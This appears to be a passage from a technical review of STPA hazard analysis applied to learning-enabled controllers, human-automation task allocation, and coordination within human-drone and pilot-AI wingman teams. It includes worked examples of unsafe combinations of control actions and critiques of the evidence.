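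These scenarios are specific enough to act on, but the comparison is weak evidence that the prompts help. It covers one unsafe control action, and Harrington already had the six earlier scenarios. A second look without prompts might also have produced new ones. The case also doesn't show that the prompts work for their intended users, engineers without human factors training, because Harrington has a degree in engineering psychology and refined the prompts with help from subject specialists. A fair test would give the same system to two groups of ordinary engineers, one with the prompts and one without.

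### Controllers that learn from data

In a conventional program, someone wrote the control algorithm and named the variables in the process model. If an analyst suspects that the brake software mistakes a skid for a stop, a programmer can check the code. A neural network learns its decision rule in training and stores it as a large set of numbers, so no line of code defines what counts as an obstacle.

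Much of STPA still works when the controller is a neural network. The analyst can write "the controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path" without knowing anything about the network, and can analyse the sensors, actuators and controlled process as usual. Analysis is harder when the feedback was right but the command was wrong. In ordinary software, the analyst would look for a flaw in the algorithm or the process model, but for a network the explanation may lie in the training data, the goal the developers set, or tests that left out the relevant situation.

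Analysts were slow to trace the causes back that far. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers from 2015 to 2023 that applied STPA to such systems, including cars, ships and robots. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and none looked inside the learned component.

Qi and colleagues proposed a variant, DeepSTPA, which adds both. Their example is an emergency brake trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives numerical rewards. DeepSTPA treats the developers as controllers, who choose the rewards, simulated situations and training settings, and get feedback from test results. One of their unsafe control actions is to design an incomplete reward. If the reward covers only collisions with whatever is in front, the car may learn to brake so hard that the driver behind cannot stop in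 time.

DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s, and the brake system picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the true values are 8 for braking and 5 for driving on, but the network estimates 6 and 7, so the car drives on. Qi and colleagues list possible causes of such errors, including poor performance in situations outside the training data, trying too few alternatives during training, and rewards too rare to learn from. Their remedies include more varied training data and additional rewards along the way.

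Examining development is clearly right, but it does not require a new method. Leveson's control structures had included development since 2004, so the problem the survey found lay more in how analysts used STPA than in the method itself. The analysis inside the network is less convincing. "Wrong hyperparameter setting" (a badly chosen training setting) gives no context in which the setting is wrong. A poor estimate of Q is a cause of the missing brake command, not a second unsafe control action. The advice to balance exploration against the use of known good actions would suit almost any reinforcement learning project, and an engineer could not test whether a product meets it.

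Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, though slower and harder to use. They rated both methods themselves, in words rather than counts, and took the STPA results from another team's analysis of a different braking system. Since DeepSTPA models more control actions, it was bound to identify more unsafe ones.

Limiting the effects of a learned controller's mistakes often helps more than explaining them. Suppose a neural network trained on fleets of up to eight drones draws up the plans for the drone fleet, and the operator launches 12. It may be impossible to predict what the network will do, but a short conventional program can check the separation of every pair of drones in a plan. For n drones there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 drones have 66, which a computer can check quickly. The requirements would be that no plan reaches the operator without passing this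 check, and that the system warns the operator when the fleet is larger than any in training. Such a check works only for hazards that someone can express as a rule, and no simple formula can establish whether a plan still serves the mission's purpose.

### Who should do what

Several of the operator's scenarios arise because the designers made one person responsible for judging every plan. It is better to question that division of work before the design is fixed, as Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) do for an advanced rotorcraft in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*. They first used STPA to derive the control responsibilities that safe flight requires, without assigning them to the pilot or the automation. Then they compared ways of dividing these responsibilities between the two, looking at the benefits and drawbacks of each for safety and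 for the pilot's work.

The order matters. If designers begin with what they can automate, the person gets whatever is left, and nobody has checked whether the leftovers make a job that someone can do. In the drone system, one responsibility is to make sure that no plan brings two drones too close together. The designers could assign it in at least three ways:

| Who checks the separation | Scenario that becomes less likely | Scenario that becomes more likely |
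|---|---|---|
| The operator | A program with wrong data blocks a safe plan | The operator misses a conflict in a hurry, or has stopped checking |
| A program, which the operator can overrule | A conflict goes unnoticed | After many false alarms, the operator overrules a correct one |
| A program, which nobody can overrule | The operator overrules a correct alarm | A program with wrong data blocks the only safe plan |

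Checking separation is arithmetic, so a program should do it. Judging whether a plan suits the mission should stay with the operator, who knows what the mission is for. It is harder to decide whether the operator should be able to overrule the program. The pilots at Warsaw needed an override and had none, but an override also lets people dismiss correct alarms. The choice depends on how often the program's data are wrong and how often operators misjudge an alarm, which STPA does not measure.

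Giving more work to the machine does not necessarily leave the person with fewer ways to cause harm. Green and colleagues counted the unsafe control actions for four designs of the self-parking car:

| Design | What the computer does | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's unsafe control actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
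| Level 2b | Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Also detects obstacles and responds to them | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's number of unsafe control actions rises as it takes over more functions, while the driver's stays at around 40. However, 12 of the driver's 44 unsafe control actions at Level 3 do not appear at Level 2b, so the designers of the Level 3 car cannot reuse the analysis of the driver from the simpler car. These counts do not measure risk, since they leave out how often each action would occur and how much damage it would do. The Level 3 car could still be the safest of the four.

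## Coordination between decision-makers

After designers divide the work between people and machines, they still have to make sure it is coordinated. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trains operators to fly a small swarm of drones called Valkyrie. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes how two roles share the work. A *mission operator* gives the drones their tasks and watches what they find. A *vehicle operator* launches and lands them and looks after their batteries. Suppose the mission operator tells drone 2 to follow a truck just as the vehicle operator is about to bring it home because its battery is low. Each command makes sense to the person who gives it, but if the drone follows the truck first, it may not have enough energy left to get back.

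*Coordination* means fitting together tasks that depend on one another. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Kip Johnson argued that safety comes partly from coordination when decision-makers are interdependent. He found that existing safety methods gave only limited guidance on coordination, so he extended Leveson's STPA and CAST. Analysts use *STPA-Coordination* to look for flawed coordination in a system before an accident, and *CAST-Coordination* to look for it when investigating one.

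Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* already had a section on coordination and communication among controllers. An analyst using ordinary STPA can also include a second person in the context of an unsafe control action, as in "the mission operator assigns a new task when the vehicle operator is recalling the drone". But the analyst has to think of the second person first, and Johnson's extensions provide questions that make this more likely.

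### Coordination and communication

Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, reduce one point from Johnson's thesis to a formula: "Coordination ≠ communication". People can talk without coordinating, and can coordinate without talking. The two drone operators could end up in any of these situations:

| | They coordinate | They do not coordinate |
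|---|---|---|
| They exchange messages | The vehicle operator reports a low battery, and the mission operator gives the truck to another drone | The vehicle operator reports a low battery, and each expects the other to recall the drone |
| They exchange no messages | The intercom is dead, but both know where a drone goes when its battery runs low, and they keep the others away from that place | The intercom is dead, and each sends a replacement drone to the same spot |

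Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, distinguish three ways controllers can take account of each other. They can send messages, watch each other, or predict what the other will do without exchanging any information. People who work side by side do a lot of watching and predicting. For example, they notice that a colleague is busy and hold back a question. A program gives no such signs unless its designers add them, so someone has to decide what the screen should show about the program's current and next tasks.

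The obvious remedy after a mix-up, adding a radio channel or another message on the display, helps if somebody lacked information, but not if two operators both know about the low battery and each leaves it to the other. Messages can also mislead, as the wingman's "Tally two" did before the Black Hawk shootdown.

Coordination can be *vertical*, between a controller and those it commands, or *lateral*, between equals. The control structures in ordinary STPA show vertical relations well, but lateral ones fit less easily. When two aircraft are on a collision course, the collision-avoidance system in one cannot command the system in the other, yet the two must not both tell their pilots to climb. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore show lateral coordination as a separate kind of link, alongside control and feedback, in their diagram of such a pair.

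### Questions for the analyst

Johnson's guidance for analysts consists of nine coordination elements and four cases of flawed coordination. The elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. The examples below illustrate how the drone team could lack each of these five. They are not findings from the Norwegian course.

| Element | What the team needs | How it could be missing |
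|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everyone knows who may order what | The mission operator says "stay on the truck" as a suggestion, and the vehicle operator takes it as an order |
| Communication | Information reaches whoever needs it | Only the vehicle operator's screen shows the low battery, so the mission operator gives the drone another task |
| Feedback | People can see what came of their commands | The mission operator orders a drone to follow a truck, and the screen does not show whether it has begun |
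| Predictability | Each can tell what the others will do next | A drone loses its radio link, and the operators do not know whether it will go on searching or fly home |
| Common understanding | All have the same picture of the situation | The mission operator marks "the truck by the barn", and the image recognition software locks on to a different truck |

A team can also go wrong in dividing a goal, sharing scarce resources, timing its actions or making joint decisions. Two drones may search the same valley while nobody searches the next one. Three drones may need the only landing pad at once. The vehicle operator may launch a relief drone so late that the truck is out of sight when the drone arrives. If two people and a program all have a say in whether to abandon the flight, they need a rule for settling disagreements.

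The elements overlap. An analyst could classify the drone with the lost radio link under predictability or under common understanding, since the operators and the people who wrote the software had different ideas of what the drone should do. Stensrud and colleagues found that the hazards in their study often involved several elements at once. The overlap matters little when an analyst uses the elements to think of scenarios, but it would make counts of accidents caused by poor authority or poor communication depend on who classified them.

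Coordination can also be dangerous when it goes as agreed. Suppose the two operators have settled into a routine where the vehicle operator always handles battery warnings. This reduces how much they need to talk, and it works for weeks. Then a warning comes while the vehicle operator is landing another drone in a gusty wind, and the mission operator ignores the warning out of habit. Each has done what the other expected, so an analyst who checked only whether the operators were coordinating would find nothing wrong.

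### From a missing recall to a requirement

STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA for examining how coordination can lead to unsafe control. Stensrud and colleagues included coordination in all four of STPA's steps. They defined losses and hazards related to coordination, drew a control structure with several levels, looked for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements, wrote loss scenarios and derived design constraints.

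For the drone with the low battery, the analysis could begin with a hazard such as "a drone is in the air without enough energy to reach a safe landing place". The control structure would show both operators, each drone with its own software, the instructor who can intervene during training, and a lateral link between the operators. One unsafe control action would be:

*The vehicle operator does not command the drone to return when its battery holds only just enough energy for the flight home.*

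An analyst with ordinary STPA would ask whether the vehicle operator saw the warning and understood it. The coordination elements lead to further explanations, in which the warning was clear:

- The operators have just switched roles, and each believes that the other is now the vehicle operator.
- The vehicle operator wants to recall the drone but thinks that the mission operator outranks a battery warning.
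- Both operators expect the drone's software to bring it home. It will, but at a level of charge that is too low for today's headwind.

Time spent on sorting this out costs energy. Let the drone be d metres from home when the warning comes, flying away at a speed of v metres per second, and let the operators need s seconds to settle who will recall it. By then it is d + vs metres away. If it returns at the same speed and needs r seconds in reserve for landing, the flight time left in the battery at the moment of the warning must be at least

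s + (d + vs)/v + r = d/v + 2s + r.

Every second of confusion therefore uses up two seconds of flight. With d = 3,000 metres, v = 15 metres per second, s = 60 seconds and r = 120 seconds, the warning has to come at least 440 seconds before the battery is empty. If the operators had agreed beforehand who recalls a drone, s would be close to zero and about 320 seconds would be enough.

The designers can set the warning two minutes earlier, which loses two minutes of useful flying on every trip, or make s smaller. Naming the current vehicle operator on both screens would help with the confusion over roles. Having the drone return home automatically unless somebody stops it would deal with all three scenarios, provided the software accounts for the wind. But it would also create a new unsafe control action, because an operator could cancel a necessary return.

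### Johnson's two tests

Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on the integration of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. This is largely a problem of coordination, because the pilot of an unmanned aircraft sits on the ground and shares the airspace with air traffic controllers and the crews of other aircraft. Johnson compared the results with the official requirements and with an official *functional hazard analysis*, in which analysts ask what would happen if each of a system's functions stopped or went wrong. STPA-Coordination gave additional recommendations and insights into hazardous coordination.

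The result is plausible because a functional hazard analysis asks what happens if a function, such as "detect other aircraft", stops. If the remote pilot and the controller each expect the other to keep the drone clear of an airliner, every function is still available, so the official method has no obvious place for this danger. But ordinary STPA would also have had an advantage over the official method here. Johnson compared the extended method with a functional hazard analysis, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the coordination steps rather than from STPA itself.

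CAST-Coordination was tested on a friendly-fire accident from the 2003 Iraq war. During the war, US Army Patriot missile batteries twice mistook coalition aircraft for hostile ones and shot them down. FlightGlobal reported that the shootdowns killed both crew of a British Tornado on 22 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar after the Patriot system had targeted the aircraft.

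Missile crews and aircrews in such a campaign are an example of lateral coordination, because neither commands the other. Each has to decide quickly whether the other is a threat. Missile crews hold their fire on the assumption that an aircraft is friendly, and its pilot flies on trusting that they know this. If either side begins to doubt the other, it may attack a friendly force in self-defence, as the F-16 incident shows.

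Johnson compared the CAST-Coordination analysis of one Patriot accident with the official investigation reports. The new method was better at identifying what had contributed to the accident and at producing recommendations on coordination. Johnson called the results of both tests promising, but they support little more than that, because the person who designed the questions also answered them and could read the official reports first.

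McCarthy's MIT thesis was a better baseline for the Patriot accidents. It had already used STAMP, without any extension for coordination, to analyse the shootdown of the Tornado. If two analysts worked from the same evidence on that accident, one with CAST and one with CAST-Coordination, comparing their findings would show Johnson's contribution more clearly than a comparison with an official report, whose writers had other duties and followed another method.

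### A pilot with an AI wingman

Most later applications come from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where Johnson supervised several master's theses. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* (Pennington, 2024) applies STPA-Coordination to the *loyal wingman*, an AI-controlled aircraft that fights alongside a human-piloted one. The US Department of Defense wanted such wingmen but had no method for making them coordinate safely with people, so the thesis treats coordination as something to design from the start.

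Pennington's analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues later covered the subject in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), published in the journal *Safety Science*.

Pennington built the analysis as a computer model instead of a set of documents. SysML is a standard language for describing systems in diagrams. RAAML extends it for safety analysis, and the Object Management Group, a standards body, published it in 2023. The model stores the links between losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, so if the designers remove one of the pilot's commands, an analyst can easily find every scenario that depended on it.

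RAAML's guidance on STPA ran to six pages with ten images and did not cover coordination, so the thesis proposes changes. Pennington and colleagues report that the modelling took 54 hours. They think practice may partly explain the change in working time between the first two steps, and that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system. They also list benefits of working in a model, such as easier revision and traceability, but these are the modellers' own impressions.

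Fifty-four hours is a short time to analyse the safety of a combat aircraft and produce 290 scenarios and factors. Even if the earlier steps had taken no time, that would leave an average of about 11 minutes for each, so many of them must be brief or variations on a pattern.

### What the counts prove

Two other theses from the institute report similar figures. Matarazzo (2025), in *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, studied a team of autonomous satellites from the Air Force Research Laboratory and derived 139 design constraints from one vertical coordination relationship. Satellites suit this kind of analysis because distance and gaps in radio contact can prevent anyone from intervening immediately, so whoever gives the orders must be able to predict how the satellite will respond.

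Matarazzo wants engineers to use the method while they are still choosing a concept, and cites studies in which early decisions determine 80 to 86 per cent of a programme's final cost. That is a good reason to think about safety early, but it supports any method that works without a finished design.

*Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements* (Shea, 2025) follows the purchase of a small drone and matches the results of STPA-Coordination to the requirements of the US military's system safety standard. This is useful because defence contractors must satisfy that standard whichever method they prefer. The analysis produced 41 design considerations for the preliminary design review and 78 for the critical design review, held when the design is nearly complete.

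Shea's figures show why such counts are a poor measure of success. The count nearly doubled between two reviews of the same drone, most likely because a more detailed design gives an analyst more to write about. The increase is not good evidence that the drone had become twice as dangerous or the method twice as good.

The number of decision-makers has a similar effect. Two operators, an instructor and three drones make six decision-makers and 15 pairs. An analyst who checked each pair against all nine coordination elements would have 15 × 9 = 135 questions to answer. A fourth drone would raise the number of pairs to 21 and the number of questions to 189, and most of the new entries would repeat what the analyst had already written about the other three drones.

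The figures of 290, 83 and 139 show that the method can be applied to human-AI teams and yields a lot of material, but not that the material was new to the designers, was correct, or prevented an accident. None of these studies measured accidents avoided. For most of the systems this would have been impossible, because teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft of this kind had not yet entered service, as Kopeikin and colleagues noted in 2023.

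Researchers could have evaluated the analysis by more than the number of considerations it produced. Designers could mark which of the 83 they had already thought of and which they would act on. A second team could analyse the same wingman with ordinary STPA for comparison. Either would cost little compared with the aircraft.

The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Johnson advised Pennington, Matarazzo and Shea and co-authored the conference presentation and the journal article. People who know a method well are likely to apply it correctly, so the evidence leaves open whether engineers who learn it from a manual would get similar results.

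### The Norwegian drone operators

The Valkyrie study is valuable because Stensrud and colleagues work in another country and watched people fly real drones. Operators in the five-day course spend a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days on flight exercises. They take turns as mission operator and vehicle operator and manage up to three drones. The researchers used voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and the discussions after each flight.

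The researchers concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one short. The operators completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud, and the researchers analysed that session in detail. In both, the operators followed the training syllabus and the operating guidelines, so rule-breaking does not explain the problems.

The most useful finding is that operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, particularly when they were switching roles. Tasks started late as a result. Someone who has been giving orders sounds the same after handing over the role, so the listener has to remember who now has the authority to say what.

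Alerts for events such as a "new detection" were helpful until several drones issued them at once. Operators then missed things or reacted late. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably and as designed when a radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but the operators could not predict what the drones would do.

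Stensrud and colleagues propose that the screen show the status of each task and who has authority to command. They recommend training with an opponent who reacts to what the operators do, and they want to strengthen the software that takes over in an emergency. One part of that software is called "Captain Sully", after the principles of emergency landing.

They also drew the team as a network whose points are tasks, such as battery management, instead of people. The lines between them represent information ("drone 2 low battery"), commands ("track vehicle") and coordination, for example during an emergency landing. This suits a team that switches roles, because an analyst can check after each switch that somebody has taken over battery management. A diagram of people would look the same after the two operators traded roles.

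It is less clear how much STPA-Coordination contributed to the findings. Before the analysis began, the observers had already noticed the loss of radio contact, the flat batteries and the mismatches between what operators intended and what the drones did, and these observations prompted it. The method may only have sorted them. Stensrud and colleagues write that it made the analysis more complete than improvised methods could, but they did not try another method on the same sessions. They also write that the resulting constraints and training helped operators and drones work together better, but they give no measurements from before and after.

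Stensrud and colleagues also present the confusion between orders and remarks among the results of their search for unsafe control actions, but it is only a possible cause of one. An example of such an action is "the vehicle operator does not land drone 2 when the mission operator has ordered it down because of an approaching aircraft". Stating the action separately from the confusion shows that some confusions are harmless, since a late response to an order to take another picture of the truck would only mean a missed picture.

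The two sessions show that such problems occur among operators who are following the rules, but not how common they are, since both sessions come from one course that the researchers' own institute runs with its own drones. The Norwegian operators use the same screen in the simulator as in flight, which makes the change easier, but Stensrud and colleagues warn that a simulator leaves out much of the stress and time pressure. A pair who coordinate smoothly in the simulator may therefore not do so when flying in a strong wind with a low battery.

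### Two loops at different speeds

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) approaches the same problem through the timing of decisions. It builds on the OODA loop, a military model in which someone repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. The person and the machine each have their own loop, possibly running at very different speeds, and they exchange information. Analysts look for failures at the points where the loops meet. The method's developers intend it to supplement the usual analyses of human factors and system safety.

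Speed matters in the Norwegian alert overload. Suppose that each of three drones reports a detection every 20 seconds, and that the operator needs 10 seconds to look at each report. Nine reports arrive every minute and the operator deals with six, so the backlog grows by three a minute. After five minutes there are 15 unread reports, and a new one will wait two and a half minutes. By then the truck may have left the road. Each report was correct and arrived promptly, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would find no missing or late feedback.

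Telling the operator to work faster would not help for long, because a fourth drone would bring the number of reports to 12 a minute. The designers could have the software combine repeated reports of the same truck, or put urgent reports first. Somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as the same truck for the first change, and what counts as urgent for the second. If the software mistakenly treats two trucks as one, the operator will never learn that there was a second.

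## Shared authority and unsafe combinations of actions

In the Norwegian drone team, both operators could send commands to the same drone, which also had its own software. When several controllers share a process, commands that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together.

Suppose a helicopter and an autonomous drone are converging at 300 metres as they search the sea for a missing swimmer. A second helicopter is at 400 metres, and the rules require 50 metres of vertical separation. The pilot of the first helicopter and the drone's software can each order the drone to climb 50 metres. If only one does, the drone levels off at 350 metres, the required distance from both helicopters. If neither does, it stays level with the first helicopter. If both do, the drone adds the two orders together and climbs to 400 metres, level with the second helicopter.

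An analyst who examined each controller separately, assuming the worst about the other, would find it hazardous for either to withhold the order to climb. Reversing these unsafe control actions gives two constraints: the pilot must order the climb, and so must the software. If both met their constraints, the drone would climb to 400 metres.

Kopeikin developed STPA-Teaming for such cases in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. Analysts use the method to look for *unsafe combinations of control actions* (UCCAs), sets of actions by several controllers that are hazardous when taken together.

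The procedure covers four problems with authority. In a *gap*, nobody acts, as when nobody in the AWACS crew took charge of the helicopters inside the zone before the Black Hawk shootdown. In an *overlap*, two controllers act where only one should, as in the double climb. A *transfer* goes wrong if control passes too early, too late or only in part. In a *mismatch*, one controller has the authority to act but another is responsible for the result, as when an aircraft's automatic hover mode has the authority and the pilot is responsible.

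### Seven dimensions and nine dynamics

Researchers have studied human teams for decades, but Kopeikin and colleagues found that most of the resulting models dealt with performance rather than safety and gave engineers little guidance on design. Their 2023 framework describes teams in STAMP terms. It begins with seven structural dimensions, which set out who the controllers are and how they are connected. The last column shows how the dimensions apply to the search for the swimmer.

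| Dimension | Possibilities | Helicopter pilot and drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines | A person and a machine |
| Hierarchical structure | One supervises the other, they are equals, or a mix | A mix: the pilot chooses the search area, but either can order a climb |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |
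| Connectivity | Links across the whole team, links to some members, or none | Linked while the radio works |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or prediction alone | Messages, and prediction if the radio fails |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, changing or improvised | Changing: the pilot can hand the drone over |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or first meeting in the field | First meeting in the field: the rescue service bought them from different makers |

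The last dimension is easy to overlook. If one company designs both the cockpit display and the drone, its engineers can agree on whether two orders to climb are cumulative. Products designed separately and first used together over the sea may each work as their manuals specify and still process each other's signals incorrectly.

The framework also has nine *dynamics*, or ways that controllers work together or change their arrangements. The examples again come from the imaginary search.

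| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' models agree | The pilot and the software use the same figure for the helicopter's height |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other without giving orders | The pilot turns left, so the software turns the drone right |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help each other complete their loops | The drone's camera shows the pilot where the swimmer is |
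| Shared authority | More than one controller can command the same process | Either can make the drone climb |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | The pilot leaves the drone's height to the software |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may command changes | The software may change the search area only while the radio is down |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of command changes | The second helicopter's pilot takes charge of the search |
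| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | A second drone arrives |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links appear or disappear | A cliff blocks the radio signal |

These nine dynamics are separate from the nine coordination elements in Johnson's method. The elements are things a team needs, such as predictability, while the dynamics describe how the team operates. A team can function without many of the dynamics. For example, if designers fix the roles for the whole flight, there is no transfer of authority to analyse.

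### 101 interactions in aerospace

Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to classify 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. Some of the systems were in service, such as drone light shows and the automatic system that stops a fighter jet from flying into the ground. Others were concepts or prototypes, including drone swarms and airliners with a single pilot and an assistant on the ground.

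They found all nine dynamics among the systems that designers were working on. Systems not yet in service also tended to have more dynamics per interaction than those already flying.

Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. According to Neogi and colleagues, the MIT researchers found most of the examples while reviewing the literature on teaming. People who write about teaming are more likely to describe an ambitious proposal than an ordinary autopilot. A changing hierarchy is also easy to add to a concept on paper, and designers may drop it when they have to get the aircraft certified. The difference between the two groups is therefore poor evidence that aviation as a whole is becoming more complex.

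A few real projects with a given dynamic are enough to show that analysts will have to deal with it, so the first finding does not depend on a representative sample. Neogi and colleagues conclude that the industry needs an accepted way to analyse these dynamics before such aircraft enter service.

### Counting the combinations

Let a team have n controllers and m actions, and let every controller be able to give every action. Each controller either gives or withholds each action, so there are nm yes-or-no choices and

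2^(nm) combinations.

In ordinary STPA, the analyst considers "provided" and "not provided" once for each controller and action, which makes 2nm entries for n controllers with m actions each. Two controllers with two actions each have 8 entries, and three controllers with three actions each have 18. If the analyst instead considers every combination of actions provided and not provided across the controllers, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations in the first case and 2⁹ = 512 in the second.

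Suppose the second action in the search for the swimmer is an order to keep the drone's camera on the swimmer, whom nobody else can see. At least one controller has to give this order, and a duplicate does no harm, but exactly one controller has to order the climb. The table shows all 16 combinations. "Too close" means that the vertical separation is breached, and "lost sight" means that the camera does not follow the swimmer.

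| | Software orders nothing | Software orders climb | Software orders camera | Software orders both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot orders nothing** | Too close, lost sight | Lost sight | Too close | Safe |
| **Pilot orders climb** | Lost sight | Too close, lost sight | Safe | Too close |
| **Pilot orders camera** | Too close | Safe | Too close | Safe |
| **Pilot orders both** | Safe | Too close | Safe | Too close |

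Ten combinations are hazardous. Four contain no order to climb, four contain two such orders, and two contain one but leave the camera without a target.

The table also shows the value of changing the command. If the order were "fly at 350 metres" instead of "climb 50 metres", a duplicate would be harmless, and only seven combinations would still be hazardous, all of them gaps. Training in teamwork would be a less reliable way to remove the hazard of duplicates.

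All 16 results apply to one context, in which the drone is level with the first helicopter and another helicopter is above. If the analyst used a table of eight contexts, like the one for the drone fleet's operator, there would be 16 × 8 = 128 cases to judge. With three controllers and three actions each, there would be 512 × 8 = 4,096 cases.

Kopeikin and colleagues deal with timing separately. When two controllers each take one action, the start or end of one action can come before or after the start or end of the other, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings. These range from "the pilot starts before the software starts" to "the software ends before the pilot ends".

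Each ordering compares only two of the four events, so it does not give a complete timeline. If every action starts before it ends, the four events can happen in six sequences, and four of the eight orderings are true in each. The analyst can often describe a danger with one ordering, without specifying when the other two events happen.

Handovers show why the orderings are useful. If the pilot stops controlling the drone before the software starts, nobody controls it in between. If the software starts first, both control it until the pilot stops. Unless the two events happen at exactly the same moment, the designers have to choose either a short gap or a short overlap and make it safe.

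### Cutting the list

Reading all 4,096 cases would be tedious because most are variations on a few themes. Neogi and colleagues write that the MIT researchers used scoping and abstraction to list, refine, prune and prioritise the combinations.

*Scoping* means deciding what to include in the analysis. If three controllers share three actions but only five of the nine pairings of controller and action are possible, the number of combinations falls from 2⁹ = 512 to 2⁵ = 32. The analyst should leave out a pairing only if the equipment prevents it, because someone can still give an order by mistake when a rule forbids it.

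Kopeikin's algorithm reduces the number of combinations to examine through *abstraction*, which means grouping cases whose differences do not matter yet. In a simplified version, the analyst first treats the team as a single controller and notes only whether anybody gives each action. Three actions then need 2³ = 8 rows, however many controllers there are. If a hazard arises whenever nobody gives the first action, that one condition covers 64 of the 512 combinations.

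Grouping can also hide the danger. In the search for the swimmer, the team as a whole can order neither action, only the climb, only the camera, or both. The first three cases are hazardous. The fourth looks safe because somebody has ordered each action, but it contains nine of the 16 combinations, and three of those include a double climb. An analyst who dismissed the fourth case as safe would miss the double climb.

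A row should therefore stay on the list until the analyst has checked whether it matters who gives the action and how many people give it. This matters for the climb but not for the camera, so the camera part needs no further detail. Neogi and colleagues likewise describe refinement as a way to find unsafe combinations that abstraction would otherwise hide.

The algorithm produces the rows and splits them up. As with Thomas's context tables, people still have to choose what goes into the list and judge which rows are hazardous.

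### From a combination to a constraint

Ordering a fixed height does not solve every problem. If the pilot orders 350 metres and the software orders 250, both heights are safe, but a drone that obeys each new order in turn will keep crossing the helicopter's path. Suppose the designers decide that only one controller may command the drone's height at a time. The pilot gets a button that hands this job to the software. One unsafe combination is:

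*Neither the pilot nor the software orders the drone to change height when it is level with the helicopter and converging with it.*

Kopeikin and colleagues look for the causes of such a combination in four steps. Here is how they might go in this case:

1. The analyst considers what could lead each controller to act this way. The pilot may believe that the software has the job, and the software may have a record that the pilot still has it.
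2. The analyst looks for causes inside each controller. The pilot may be busy looking for the swimmer, or the software may have an old position for the helicopter.
3. The analyst goes through the nine dynamics. Under transfer of authority, the software may have refused the handover. Under dynamic connectivity, its refusal may not have reached the cockpit.
4. The analyst looks for other causes, such as a broken altitude sensor, in much the same way as in ordinary STPA.

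The control structure helps with the third step because it includes, for each controller, a model of that controller's collaborators as well as models of the process, other controllers and the surroundings. The analyst can therefore examine the pilot's beliefs about the software separately from the pilot's beliefs about the drone's height.

A finished scenario could read:

*The pilot presses the handover button. The software has just lost its satellite position, so it refuses the job. The refusal appears as a small amber symbol on a page of the display that the pilot does not have open. The pilot believes that the software now controls the height. In the software's record, the pilot still does.*

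Neither controller has broken a rule, and each would have behaved safely if the other had been in charge. The scenario leads to constraints such as these:

- C-1: The pilot must remain in control of the height until the software has accepted the job, and the main display must always name the current controller.
- C-2: The software must report a refusal with an audible warning.
- C-3: A handover must not begin unless the drone is already at a safe height or at least D metres from the helicopter.

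The designers can calculate D from the time a failed handover would cost. Suppose that the warning takes 2 seconds to reach the cockpit, the pilot needs 8 seconds to react, and the drone needs 10 seconds to climb 50 metres. If the two aircraft approach each other at 60 metres per second,

D = 60 × (2 + 8 + 10) = 1,200 metres.

An engineer can test C-3 in a simulator by making the software refuse at the worst moment. The pilot's eight seconds are the least certain figure in the sum, because a pilot who has just handed over a task has little reason to expect it back.

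Kopeikin also links each result to the design decision behind it. The thesis adapts *intent specification*, which documents a system at several levels, from its purpose down to its components, so that readers can see why each part exists. The scenario above depends on the decision to allow handovers in flight, so designers who want to keep the button can see how many extra constraints it requires.

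### Pilots with drones, and aircraft linked by laser

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on *manned-unmanned teaming*, in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft and one or more drones carry out a mission together. The analysis found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not.

Analysts had already applied ordinary STPA to teams of this kind. Robertson's 2019 master's thesis, *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, examined drones that the Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to use as wingmen for fighter pilots. Robertson argued that earlier analyses of autonomous drones had dealt with reliability instead of safety. Security was also a concern, since an enemy who intercepted the team's images or messages could prepare a counterattack.

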